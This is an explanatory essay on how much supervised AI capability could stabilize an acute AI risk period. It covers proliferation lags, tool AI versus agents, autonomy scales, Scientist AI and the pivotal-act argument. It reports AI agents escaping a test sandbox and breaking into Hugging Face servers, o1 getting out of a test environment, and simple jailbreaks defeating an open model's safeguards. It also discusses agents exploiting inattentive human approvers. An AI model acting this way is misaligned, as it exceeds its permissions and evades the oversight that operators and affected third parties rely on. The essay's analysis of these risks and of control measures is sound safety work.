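# How much AI capability is enough to stabilize a dangerous period without autonomous systems

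## The dangerous period and what would end it

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe with artificial intelligence (AI) and nothing reliably prevents it. Writers who expect such a period disagree about how much AI capability the world would need to get through it. Some think that AI working under human supervision could do most of what is needed by strengthening defences, helping states check that others keep their agreements, and speeding up research on safe AI. Others think that only a system acting on its own could be decisive. The answer depends on what the AI has to do, against which threat, and how much time there is.

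### Why some writers expect one

The expectation of a dangerous period rests on how capabilities spread. The first developer of a dangerous system is a single actor, which governments can watch, regulate or bargain with. Then rivals catch up, somebody publishes a comparable model for anyone to download, and the cost of running it falls. Every new holder adds another chance of malice, recklessness or accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a 0.5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 2.5% with five holders and about 39% with a hundred. Real actors are neither identical nor independent, so these figures are not estimates, but they show how the overall risk can be high even if most actors behave well, when one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

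The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this worry in general form in 2019 as the vulnerable world hypothesis. It says that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. There is no effective global governance to solve problems that states must solve together. And people's motives vary so much that a few would use a civilization-destroying weapon even if they would suffer greatly for it.

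Bostrom's best-known example is a world whose physics lets anyone set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. Cities there would probably not last long, however peaceful most people were. His other cases can arise without malice: states may have strong reasons to strike first, many actors may each do a little harm that adds up to ruin, or a technology may carry a hidden danger that its inventors discover only by triggering it. The general remedy he considers is drastic, with far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Other remedies are conceivable, because the hypothesis concerns capabilities that would devastate an unreformed world, and whether a capability would do so depends partly on what defences exist when it arrives.

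Toby Ord, another philosopher, argues that the danger is temporary. In his view, the risks humanity creates for itself have far exceeded all natural ones since the invention of nuclear weapons. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) over the coming century at about one in six. Humanity could not survive many centuries at that level of risk, so the period must be short by historical standards, ending either when people reduce the risk or when a catastrophe happens. Ord calls the safe state beyond it existential security, in which the risk is low, though not necessarily zero, and stays low. The acute risk period that writers on AI describe would be a shorter and more dangerous part of Ord's period, and they usually measure it in years or decades.

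### Ending the period and stabilizing it

A world can leave a dangerous period in two ways. It can end the danger more or less at once, for instance through a pivotal act, a single action that stops others from causing an AI catastrophe for a long time. Or it can stabilize the situation, which means lowering the yearly risk and keeping it falling.

Some arithmetic shows how different these demands are. Let h(t) be the hazard rate, the risk per year at time t given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The chance of getting to time T without one is then

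S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

Only the total hazard over time matters, so a few years of high risk can be as dangerous as many years of low risk. The table applies the formula to some invented paths that all start at 3% a year. Nobody has measured the real hazard, and 3% is not a forecast. For comparison, Ord's estimate of one in six per century, which concerns a worse class of event, comes to less than 0.2% a year.

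| Path of the yearly hazard (illustration) | Survival after 20 years | After 100 years | For all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3% | 55% | 5% | 0% |
| Halves every 5 years | 82% | 81% | 81% |
| Halves every 10 years | 72% | 65% | 65% |
| Stays at 3% for 10 years, then halves every 5 | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Stays at 3% for 10 years, then drops to zero | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Falls as 3% ÷ (1 + t/5) | 79% | 63% | 0% |

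A hazard that starts at 3% a year and halves every five years leaves about an 81% chance of never having the catastrophe, even without a pivotal act. The total risk is the same as about 7.2 years at a steady 3% followed by perfect safety, so a pivotal act would have to come within roughly seven years to do better, even if the act itself carried no risk. If it came after three years but had more than about a 12% chance of causing the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, the gradual path would still be safer.

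If the halving starts ten years later, the chance of avoiding catastrophe drops from 81% to 60%. Even a hazard that keeps falling may not fall fast enough. In the last row, the risk declines forever, but so slowly that the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain in the end.

A smoothly falling risk curve leaves out the continuing arrival of new AI systems, each of which may push the hazard back up. For the yearly risk to halve every five years, protection has to improve faster than the threat throughout the period, including the years when capability is growing fastest. The case for stabilizing without a single decisive action is therefore mathematically sound, but it is still unclear whether anyone can make the risk fall this way.

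### How quickly capability spreads

The proliferation lag is the time between the first developer reaching a capability and many others having it. It is easiest to estimate from open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models.

The newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, puts the strongest open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind proprietary models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open model's score on a composite index of ability. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's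 *Open-weight models*, a running collection of the research group's estimates, gives average lags close to Kimi's, at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

The lag has been longer for attacks on computer systems, though at least one series of measurements shows it shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on end-to-end attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and on the networks it matched a closed model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged that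 GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would match the large jump that closed models had made in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to that model because it considered the model's ability to build complete working attacks so dangerous. By late September, five months after the announcement, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open model GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison calls for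 some care. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability.

A fair estimate for late 2026 is that open models trail the frontier by about three months in general ability and by four to seven months in cyberattack. Both figures need adjusting before they can be applied to catastrophic risk. They compare public release dates, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have had the same ability earlier in private models, which would make the true lag longer. How many people can use an open model also depends on hardware. The largest ones need expensive machines, but in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards caught up with the frontier within a year or less. None of these estimates covers biological weapons. The spread can't be reversed, because once a developer has published the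 weights, AISI notes, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

### The July 2026 incident

Disaster could also come from developers losing control of their own systems, with no attacker involved. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) while testing the hacking ability of several models, including an unreleased research model. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry.

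OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI's customers lost nothing. The company quarantined the research model's weights, delayed its main training runs and called the incident a "warning shot". It said many other models, including open ones, would soon reach comparable capabilities.

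The timing is more worrying. The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research, which examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request, counted about 700 agents that took part. The incident was not a catastrophe, and OpenAI had deliberately run the test with weaker safeguards than it uses for its products. But it is an example of Bostrom's hidden dangers rather than the work of one of his villains, so a count of potential sources of catastrophe has to include well-meaning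 developers.

The political response came within two days of OpenAI's admission, when Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that the power would apply to a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend.

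Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill covering AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the system earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. At the end of November the bill was still in committee, but Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted it passed before the new Congress meets in January.

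As drafted, the bill would probably not have covered the July breach that prompted it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and a covered system must be one that the company offers to third parties, but the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A switch also would not have helped much during the week when OpenAI did not know that anything needed switching off. The bill does little about proliferation, because its revenue threshold leaves out anyone who runs a downloaded model privately. It offers partial protection against loss of control at a handful of large companies.

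### The view that there is no special period

Not everyone accepts that there is a special period to get through. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Because firms, professions and laws adapt slowly, such technologies take decades to change the world, and societies learn to manage the harms along the way. On this view, a model's performance on tests is a poor guide to its power in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put meaningful probabilities on AI catastrophe. If they are right, a figure like 3% can be no more than an exercise. They recommend resilience, meaning stronger defences where attacks land and institutions that can absorb shocks. They are wary of policies to stop the spread of AI because they think such policies concentrate power and create single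 points of failure.

If they are right, the question of how much capability is enough becomes much less urgent. Ordinary institutions with supervised AI tools would be enough, and a pivotal act would create a grave danger to remove an imaginary one. The July incident fits their view better than talk of rogue AI might suggest, since the damage was limited and the companies investigated and repaired it. The proliferation figures fit less well, because slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not slow an attacker, who needs only to download a model and has no regulator to satisfy. The disagreement depends mainly on whether AI can cause harm from which there is no recovery. Resilience is a good answer to shocks that leave a society able to learn from them, but nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether all AI shocks will be of that kind.

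### Three jobs, and what counts as enough

If there is an acute risk period, as some expect, AI could help stabilize it through defence, verification and research. Success in each depends on finishing the work before a particular deadline, rather than on having more intelligence.

Defenders have to act within the proliferation lag, which AISI describes as preparation time for those who already have access to the best closed models. Defensive AI is enough if defenders can find the weaknesses that a new capability exposes, repair them and get the repairs installed before that capability becomes common, and can do it again for the next generation. Anthropic attempted this with its restricted release of Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That number is impressive, but it doesn't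 measure how many vulnerabilities remain or how many of the known ones the software's owners have fixed. Some defences also take longer than a few months, however capable the AI is. For example, stockpiling protective equipment against an engineered disease depends on how quickly factories can make it and suppliers can deliver it.

Verification matters if states or companies agree on capability restraint (slowing, limiting or halting the development of more capable AI). AI capability is enough for this purpose if inspectors can detect a violation of a stated size early enough for the other parties to respond before the violator gains the forbidden capability. The method must also raise few false alarms and protect legitimate secrets, or the parties will not accept it. Because detection depends on access to the relevant data centres, a modest AI with good access might pass this test where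 a very capable one without access would fail.

Research is the hardest of the three to specify. Supervised AI does enough of it if, before developers build the next generation of systems, people have methods for controlling that generation and good reason to believe those methods work. Producing many plausible papers would not meet this standard. OpenAI set itself a similar standard after the July incident, in which its safeguards were behind its models' capabilities. It spoke of keeping safeguards ahead of capabilities and pacing those capabilities where necessary.

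The requirements are linked. An agreement that delayed the next dangerous capability by a year would more than double the preparation time cyber defenders now get, and would give safety researchers an extra year too. So the better such an agreement can be verified, the less capable AI needs to be for defence or research.

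## What "without autonomy" means

Capability is how well a system does a task, while autonomy is how little people take part as it does so. A very capable AI system can therefore still wait for a person's approval before it acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats the degree of autonomy as something developers choose, separately from what the system is able to do. One of its examples is an agent with a lot of autonomy but almost no power, which works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision and has a calculator as its only tool.

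The phrase "without autonomous systems" is still ambiguous, because a system can be autonomous in several ways. It can plan the steps toward a goal that people give it. It can work for a long time before anyone reviews what it has done. It can also have authority, meaning that its results take effect without anyone's approval, as when it installs a patch or sends money. A system can have a lot of one kind of autonomy and little of another. A translation program on a website plans nothing but has full authority over the text, since the translated page appears without anyone checking it. An agent that spends a week designing a vaccine and then hands over a file does a lot of planning and unreviewed work but has no authority to put the design into use.

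Authority determines whether a mistake affects the world directly. Planning and unreviewed time mostly determine how hard it is for a person to understand what they are approving. A supervised agent plans and carries out long tasks without review along the way, but it has little authority because people must approve its results before they take effect. Tool AI is more restricted, since it only answers, predicts or designs, and people choose what to do and carry it out.

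### How published schemes grade autonomy

Engineers were grading automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea machines, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed a scheme for AI, summarized in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), that grades the machine's role, while Feng and colleagues grade the user's. This can cause confusion because both schemes use the term "consultant". In Morris's scheme, the consultant is an AI that takes on a substantive role only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng's it is the user, whom the agent asks for advice while leading the work.

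The table sets Feng and colleagues' five levels against the three scales.

| Level (the user's role) | Planning | Unreviewed time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans and the agent helps on request | Very short | None without the user's agreement |
| 2, collaborator | User and agent share it | Short, with the work in full view | The agent does its own tasks, but the user can take over |
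| 3, consultant | The agent plans and asks for the user's views | Longer, with regular consultation | The agent acts, but the user can pause it and request changes |
| 4, approver | The agent plans alone | Until it gets stuck or needs an approval | The agent acts, except where it needs approval |
| 5, observer | The agent plans alone | The whole task | Full, apart from an emergency off-switch |

Everything in the table rises together from one level to the next, so no level corresponds exactly to a supervised agent. Level 4 is the closest, but it covers very different arrangements. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent researches the economic effects of AI and interrupts its user only for passwords and to confirm the format of the report. The user could also tell it to ask before sending anything off the computer. Both versions would be at level 4, but only the second would be low on authority.

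Feng and colleagues see another weakness in relying on user approval. Suppose one agent can earn money on its own, while another can do so only after its user clicks a button. A safety test might pass the second agent because it can't earn money without help, yet the two are about equally risky if the user will always click. Users who lose interest may approve requests without reading them, and an agent with bad aims could exploit that. It is also hard for an agent to recognize which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

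The paper's definition of a user also includes other AI systems. That makes sense for engineers who connect many agents, but a level 1 agent might then take all its instructions from a level 5 agent, with no human involved. For getting through a dangerous period, low authority has to mean approval by a person, or by a fixed check that people chose in advance and understand.

To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then with approvals only, then with advice, and so on until it succeeds often enough. The agent's level is determined by the least help it needs to do so. This is a useful test of what a system could do if people left it alone, but it fits awkwardly with their claim that autonomy is a design choice, because an agent that needs no help counts as level 5 even if its owner makes it ask permission for everything. They also propose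 that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run with given tools in a given environment. A new tool would require a new certificate, which is sensible, since adding access to a database or a bank account can change an agent's authority without changing the model.

### Tool AI and its relatives

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early case for AI that leaves action to people. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints it from his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on making superhuman AI safe. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. In his account, tools and agents are both instructed to calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the existing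 data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarizes the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out, and Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all existing software.

Karnofsky's distinction is therefore about authority, since his tool may plan as well as any agent. Some people told him that a very capable AI would have to improve itself and would become an agent in the process. He replied that people could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. Others worried that the AI would have to act to gather data. Karnofsky answered that it could recommend what data to collect, and that people could stop reviewing particular kinds of collection once experience showed they were safe.

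Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, had argued earlier that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and pick good answers out of an enormous number of bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague because it did not explain why a powerful search could not run as a tool, as searches in ordinary software do. Their disagreement is about what happens inside the system, which none of the three scales measures.

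In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom divided advanced AI into four types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues long-range objectives on its own. A tool is a system that its designers did not build to pursue goals. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 15*, arranges these types by how goal-directed they are and how much control people keep over what they do. Both matter because an oracle might be a mere tool, or it might be an agent that has goals but is only allowed to answer questions. Such an agent has no authority, but it could have a reason to slant its answers.

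Bostrom doubted that tools would stay safe as they became more capable. A program that solves very hard problems may have to plan its own search for the solution, and he imagined such a plan starting with acquiring more computers and removing people who might interrupt. He suggested that if this behaviour can arise by accident, it might be better to build an agent deliberately, so that programmers can see what it is aiming at. He also pointed out that a perfectly working oracle would give its operator enormous power, so safety would still depend on who controls it and what they do with it.

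In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether advanced AI would come as a single mind. He describes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks. One of those tasks is developing new services, so the collection can learn to do anything without any single system having to. Agents are one product among many. To cure cancer, for instance, separate systems would model cells, design experiments and compare proposals, rather than one powerful system pursuing the cure as its goal. Physicians, regulators and funding bodies would still make the decisions they make now. Drexler counts that human oversight as part of the task, since law and ethics already require it.

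His proposal lets each service plan extensively and work for long periods without review, but keeps people in charge of the important decisions. He did not think this removed the danger, because the same services could help someone build a risky agent or help a malicious person directly.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, draws the line elsewhere. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and for building tools that have at most two of the three. He argues that the full combination would let AI replace human decision-makers wholesale. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable at one task but does nothing by itself. One advantage of his rule is that a regulator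 could relax one limit while tightening another. But the rule also permits narrow systems with full authority, and one that attacks computer networks could be very dangerous.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, turned the idea into a scenario in 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts and described a world, in the years up to 2035, that gets many of the benefits people expect from human-level AI by using tool AI, meaning powerful systems with limited agency. Foresight said the scenario was neither a prediction nor an endorsement. Nearly every expert interviewed preferred such a future, at least in the near term. A member of the project later explained that people mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution and might have reacted differently to a permanent one. An interim solution may be enough to help stabilize the acute risk period,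 since tool AI would have to remain the normal arrangement only until better protections were in place.

### How Scientist AI would work

Karnofsky expected a tool to have no goals of its own, just as Google Maps has none. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning, does not assume this of a very capable AI, and proposes a way to design and train one so that goals do not emerge. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ability to act on the world). They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the loss-of-control dangers they describe. Their proposed Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and could act only by reporting probabilities.

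It has two parts. The world model takes in observations and proposes theories about what caused them. It gives more weight to theories that fit the observations well and that are simple:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−L)

Here L is the length of the theory's description in bits, so each extra bit halves the theory's weight. An observation may be that somebody wrote a certain sentence. The sentence itself may be false, so the theories have to allow for the possibility that the writer was mistaken or lying. An ordinary language model differs in an important way, because it learns from its training text what people would write.

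The inference machine then answers questions, using all the theories and not just the best one:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Nobody could add up every possible theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum, partly by training on artificial examples generated by the world model. The system keeps no memory between questions and has no lasting aim. Its forecasts could still change events, as a published election forecast might, so Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it to predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist.

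The same machinery could check what other AI systems propose to do. Suppose an agent proposes a command on a hospital's network, and two theories fit the evidence equally well. According to the simpler theory, the command only updates some records, and the chance of harm is 1%. The other theory takes two more bits to describe and implies that the command also disables an alarm, which makes the chance of harm 60%. The theories get weights of 80% and 20%, and the overall chance of harm is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 13%. If the hospital has set its limit at 5%, the check blocks the command. A system that trusted only the most likely theory would have reported 1% and let it through. (The numbers are invented, but the averaging is what Bengio and colleagues propose.)

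Scientist AI would be fully a tool AI when used as a research assistant. Using it to check an agent would still involve autonomy, because the agent could act without asking a person each time. Scientist AI would apply a limit that people had set in advance, which might make the agent much safer than an unchecked one.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach a goal, then does it. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers, along with laws and treaties, because they don't think any technical measure would be enough. They also require the screening system to be at least as capable as the system it checks. If ordinary agents keep improving faster than Scientist AI, it will meet that requirement only for older agents.

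Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. The proposal is a research plan and reports no test of a complete system. Researchers had used neural networks to propose causal theories and sample them in roughly the right proportions, but only in narrow domains and with networks much smaller than the leading models. Bengio and colleagues say no one has yet shown how these methods could scale. In the short term, they plan to adapt an existing frontier model to estimate harm. This is much more achievable but loses many of the promised guarantees, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. Scientist AI is a good argument that intelligence does not have to come with goals, but it would be risky to plan for the acute risk period assuming the full version will be ready in time.

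### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AI is unstable even if it is possible. The argument is partly about economics and partly about intelligence.

The economic half starts with customers, who want directions only because they want to get somewhere. A person who has to approve each step also slows the process down, and this matters more as the AI gets faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that if review takes up a fraction f of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/f times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program, so improving the program can at most double the speed of the process.

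Human approval delays slow work proportionally less, at least at first. If an AI takes eight hours to do a task and a person takes ten minutes to approve the result, review is only 2% of the total time. But if the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the task takes just under five minutes and the approval still takes ten. The whole process is then about 33 times faster than before, while a competitor who skips approval gets the full hundredfold speedup.

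People may also stop adding anything. Gwern describes how in "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, the humans went from choosing most of the moves to picking among the computers' suggestions. By around 2007, players were increasingly losing through their own mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks. Even Google Maps looks less like a tool on close inspection. Google presumably tests changes on its users to increase their use of the service, and millions of drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic it then measures.

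Gwern also claims that agents are better thinkers. A system that can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources. For example, suppose a number between 0 and 1 separates two classes of object, and a learner wants to find it to within a thousandth. The learner needs on the order of a thousand randomly chosen examples, but only ten if it can choose them, because it can test the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, a program that first learned to predict human players' moves in the board game Go and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

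Two related arguments support the same conclusion. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if people ask a tool for the best plan with the resources they have, their most effective resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers want that. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of a test environment to fix a broken test.

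The economic half has held up well as a prediction, as AI companies now sell agents because their customers want them. It is less convincing as an account of what humanity needs during a dangerous period. Drexler accepts that speed will favour direct AI control in missile guidance and financial trading, where a delay can mean defeat. But he notes that people have revised nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy includes very fast responses. If an AI can make excellent strategic decisions, it can also offer people excellent options, and in an emergency they can choose quickly from a short list. They can also approve a rule in advance that lets machines respond at once. This reply works well for decisions with a few clear options, but less well when there are thousands of urgent decisions that each need some thought.

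Most of Gwern's examples in the intelligence half of the argument show that planning and long stretches of unreviewed work are valuable, not that authority makes a system more intelligent. When AlphaGo played against itself, its moves affected nothing outside the computer, and a system can choose its own training examples without permission to spend money. The exception is learning from the physical world. An AI that has to wait for approval before every laboratory experiment will learn more slowly than one that doesn't, though people could approve a whole series of experiments at once.

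After Gwern wrote, models trained to predict fixed collections of text became far more capable than his argument suggested they would, although developers have since added a great deal of training by trial and error. But these models also blurred the boundary between tools and agents that tool AI depends on. Gwern later added that the worry about tools containing agents had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, a text predictor, could act like an agent.

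Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Karnofsky similarly conceded in 2012 that some people might well build agents to gain power over their rivals, and thought this called for security measures to stop them. If the aim is to get through a limited period, slowing adoption could be enough, provided the people who do hand over authority to AI can't use the advantage to overwhelm everyone else.

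### Some hard cases

Suppose a model examines a thousand codebases for security flaws over a weekend, and engineers approve each repair before it goes into use. The model does much of its own planning and works for long periods without review, but it is a supervised agent because its repairs have no effect until someone approves them. That could change if the engineers had far more repairs to read than they could understand, since their approval would then be a formality. It could also change if the model were able to get around the approval step. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission. A system's authority therefore depends on what its surroundings physically prevent it from doing, and its instructions alone are a poor guide.

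A proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, can accept a mathematical proof that a model found by itself and no person has read. Although no person has approved the proof itself, people chose the statement to prove and decided in advance to trust the checker, which applies fixed rules that they understand. The model therefore needs very little authority, however long and strange its work was. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A learned estimate of harm, like the one Scientist AI would provide, is a much weaker check because it can be wrong in ways that nobody can see.

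The hardest case is an AI adviser that has no formal authority but whose advice people always follow. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre describes a chief executive whose AI repeatedly gives good advice, and asks when the human role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". Competition makes this more likely, since rivals who hesitate will fall behind. Grace's reading guide adds that an AI that misunderstands what its user values won't know which features of its plan to point out, and that a short summary of a complicated future can easily omit the one detail that would have made the user refuse.

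Approvers who always agree with an AI may have ceded control to it, or its advice may have been good every time. A better test is to mix deliberately bad proposals with the real ones and count how many of the bad ones the approvers reject. Their approval is a real check if they reject most of them, but if they accept them all, the system has authority in practice, regardless of the organization's rules.

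### Who should make the decisions

THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports on a draft code for Microsoft's own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement is more demanding and directly relevant to what happened in July. A shutdown rule alone would permit a great deal of autonomy, since even a fully autonomous agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme has an off-switch. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

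In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies publicly disagreed about how much authority AI should eventually have. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

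Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The companies compete with one another, and "keeping humans in charge" is easy for a chief executive to say, so the statements are weak evidence of how any of them will behave.

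Amodei's distinction is still useful because it shows that authority varies in scope as well as degree. A self-driving car has complete authority over the steering and none over the destination or the traffic laws. Most proposals for AI defence fall between the car and the government. A system with standing permission to disconnect infected networks would have a narrow task, but it could shut down a hospital or a power company without human approval. If governments and companies granted enough such permissions, they could hand over much of the control that all sides in the November dispute say they want to keep.

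## The argument that only an autonomous system can be decisive

Some writers doubt that any AI weak enough to supervise safely could end the acute risk period. The best-known version of this argument is in points 4 to 9 of *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Yudkowsky concludes that any AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop other people from building a dangerous one. He does not argue for building a strong one, because he expects that to end in extinction as well.

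### The premises

With the wording tightened, the argument runs as follows.

1. A few years after the leading developer becomes able to build a world-destroying AI, several others will be able to, and then weaker and weaker actors.
2. If the leading actors all refrain, they only delay this, unless progress in computer hardware and software stops completely across the whole world.
3. So while few actors have such AI, one of them must use it to carry out a pivotal act.
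4. An AI able to carry out a pivotal act could also kill everybody, so weakness cannot be what keeps it safe.
5. Therefore there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning pivotal acts within reach of an AI too weak to be dangerous.

The conclusion follows from premise 4 alone. Premises 1 to 3 explain why it matters, because it would make no difference that all pivotal acts were dangerous if the world did not need one. Yudkowsky says it is easy to build something harmless, such as a sponge, but a sponge does not stop a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

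Yudkowsky has two main reasons for premise 4. First, if people could do the pivotal act with the abilities they already have, they would not be waiting for AI, so the AI must work out things that they can't. Second, abilities generalize. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, and he thinks the same is true of skills that could save or destroy the world. He compares a working pivotal system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators actively maintain the properties that stop it from melting down.

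### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which developers train and run most AI. He imagines tiny machines that find and destroy every one. He uses this as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires, and says he would not want an AI to do it. The machines would have to operate in a hugely complicated open environment, which would make the system needlessly hard to align with its developers' intentions. He chose an example he could disown because every pivotal act he knows of is far outside what politicians would discuss.

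He uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe, asking how each would apply to a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. In his experience, either the proposed system could never do anything that powerful, or the method would not make such a powerful system safe.

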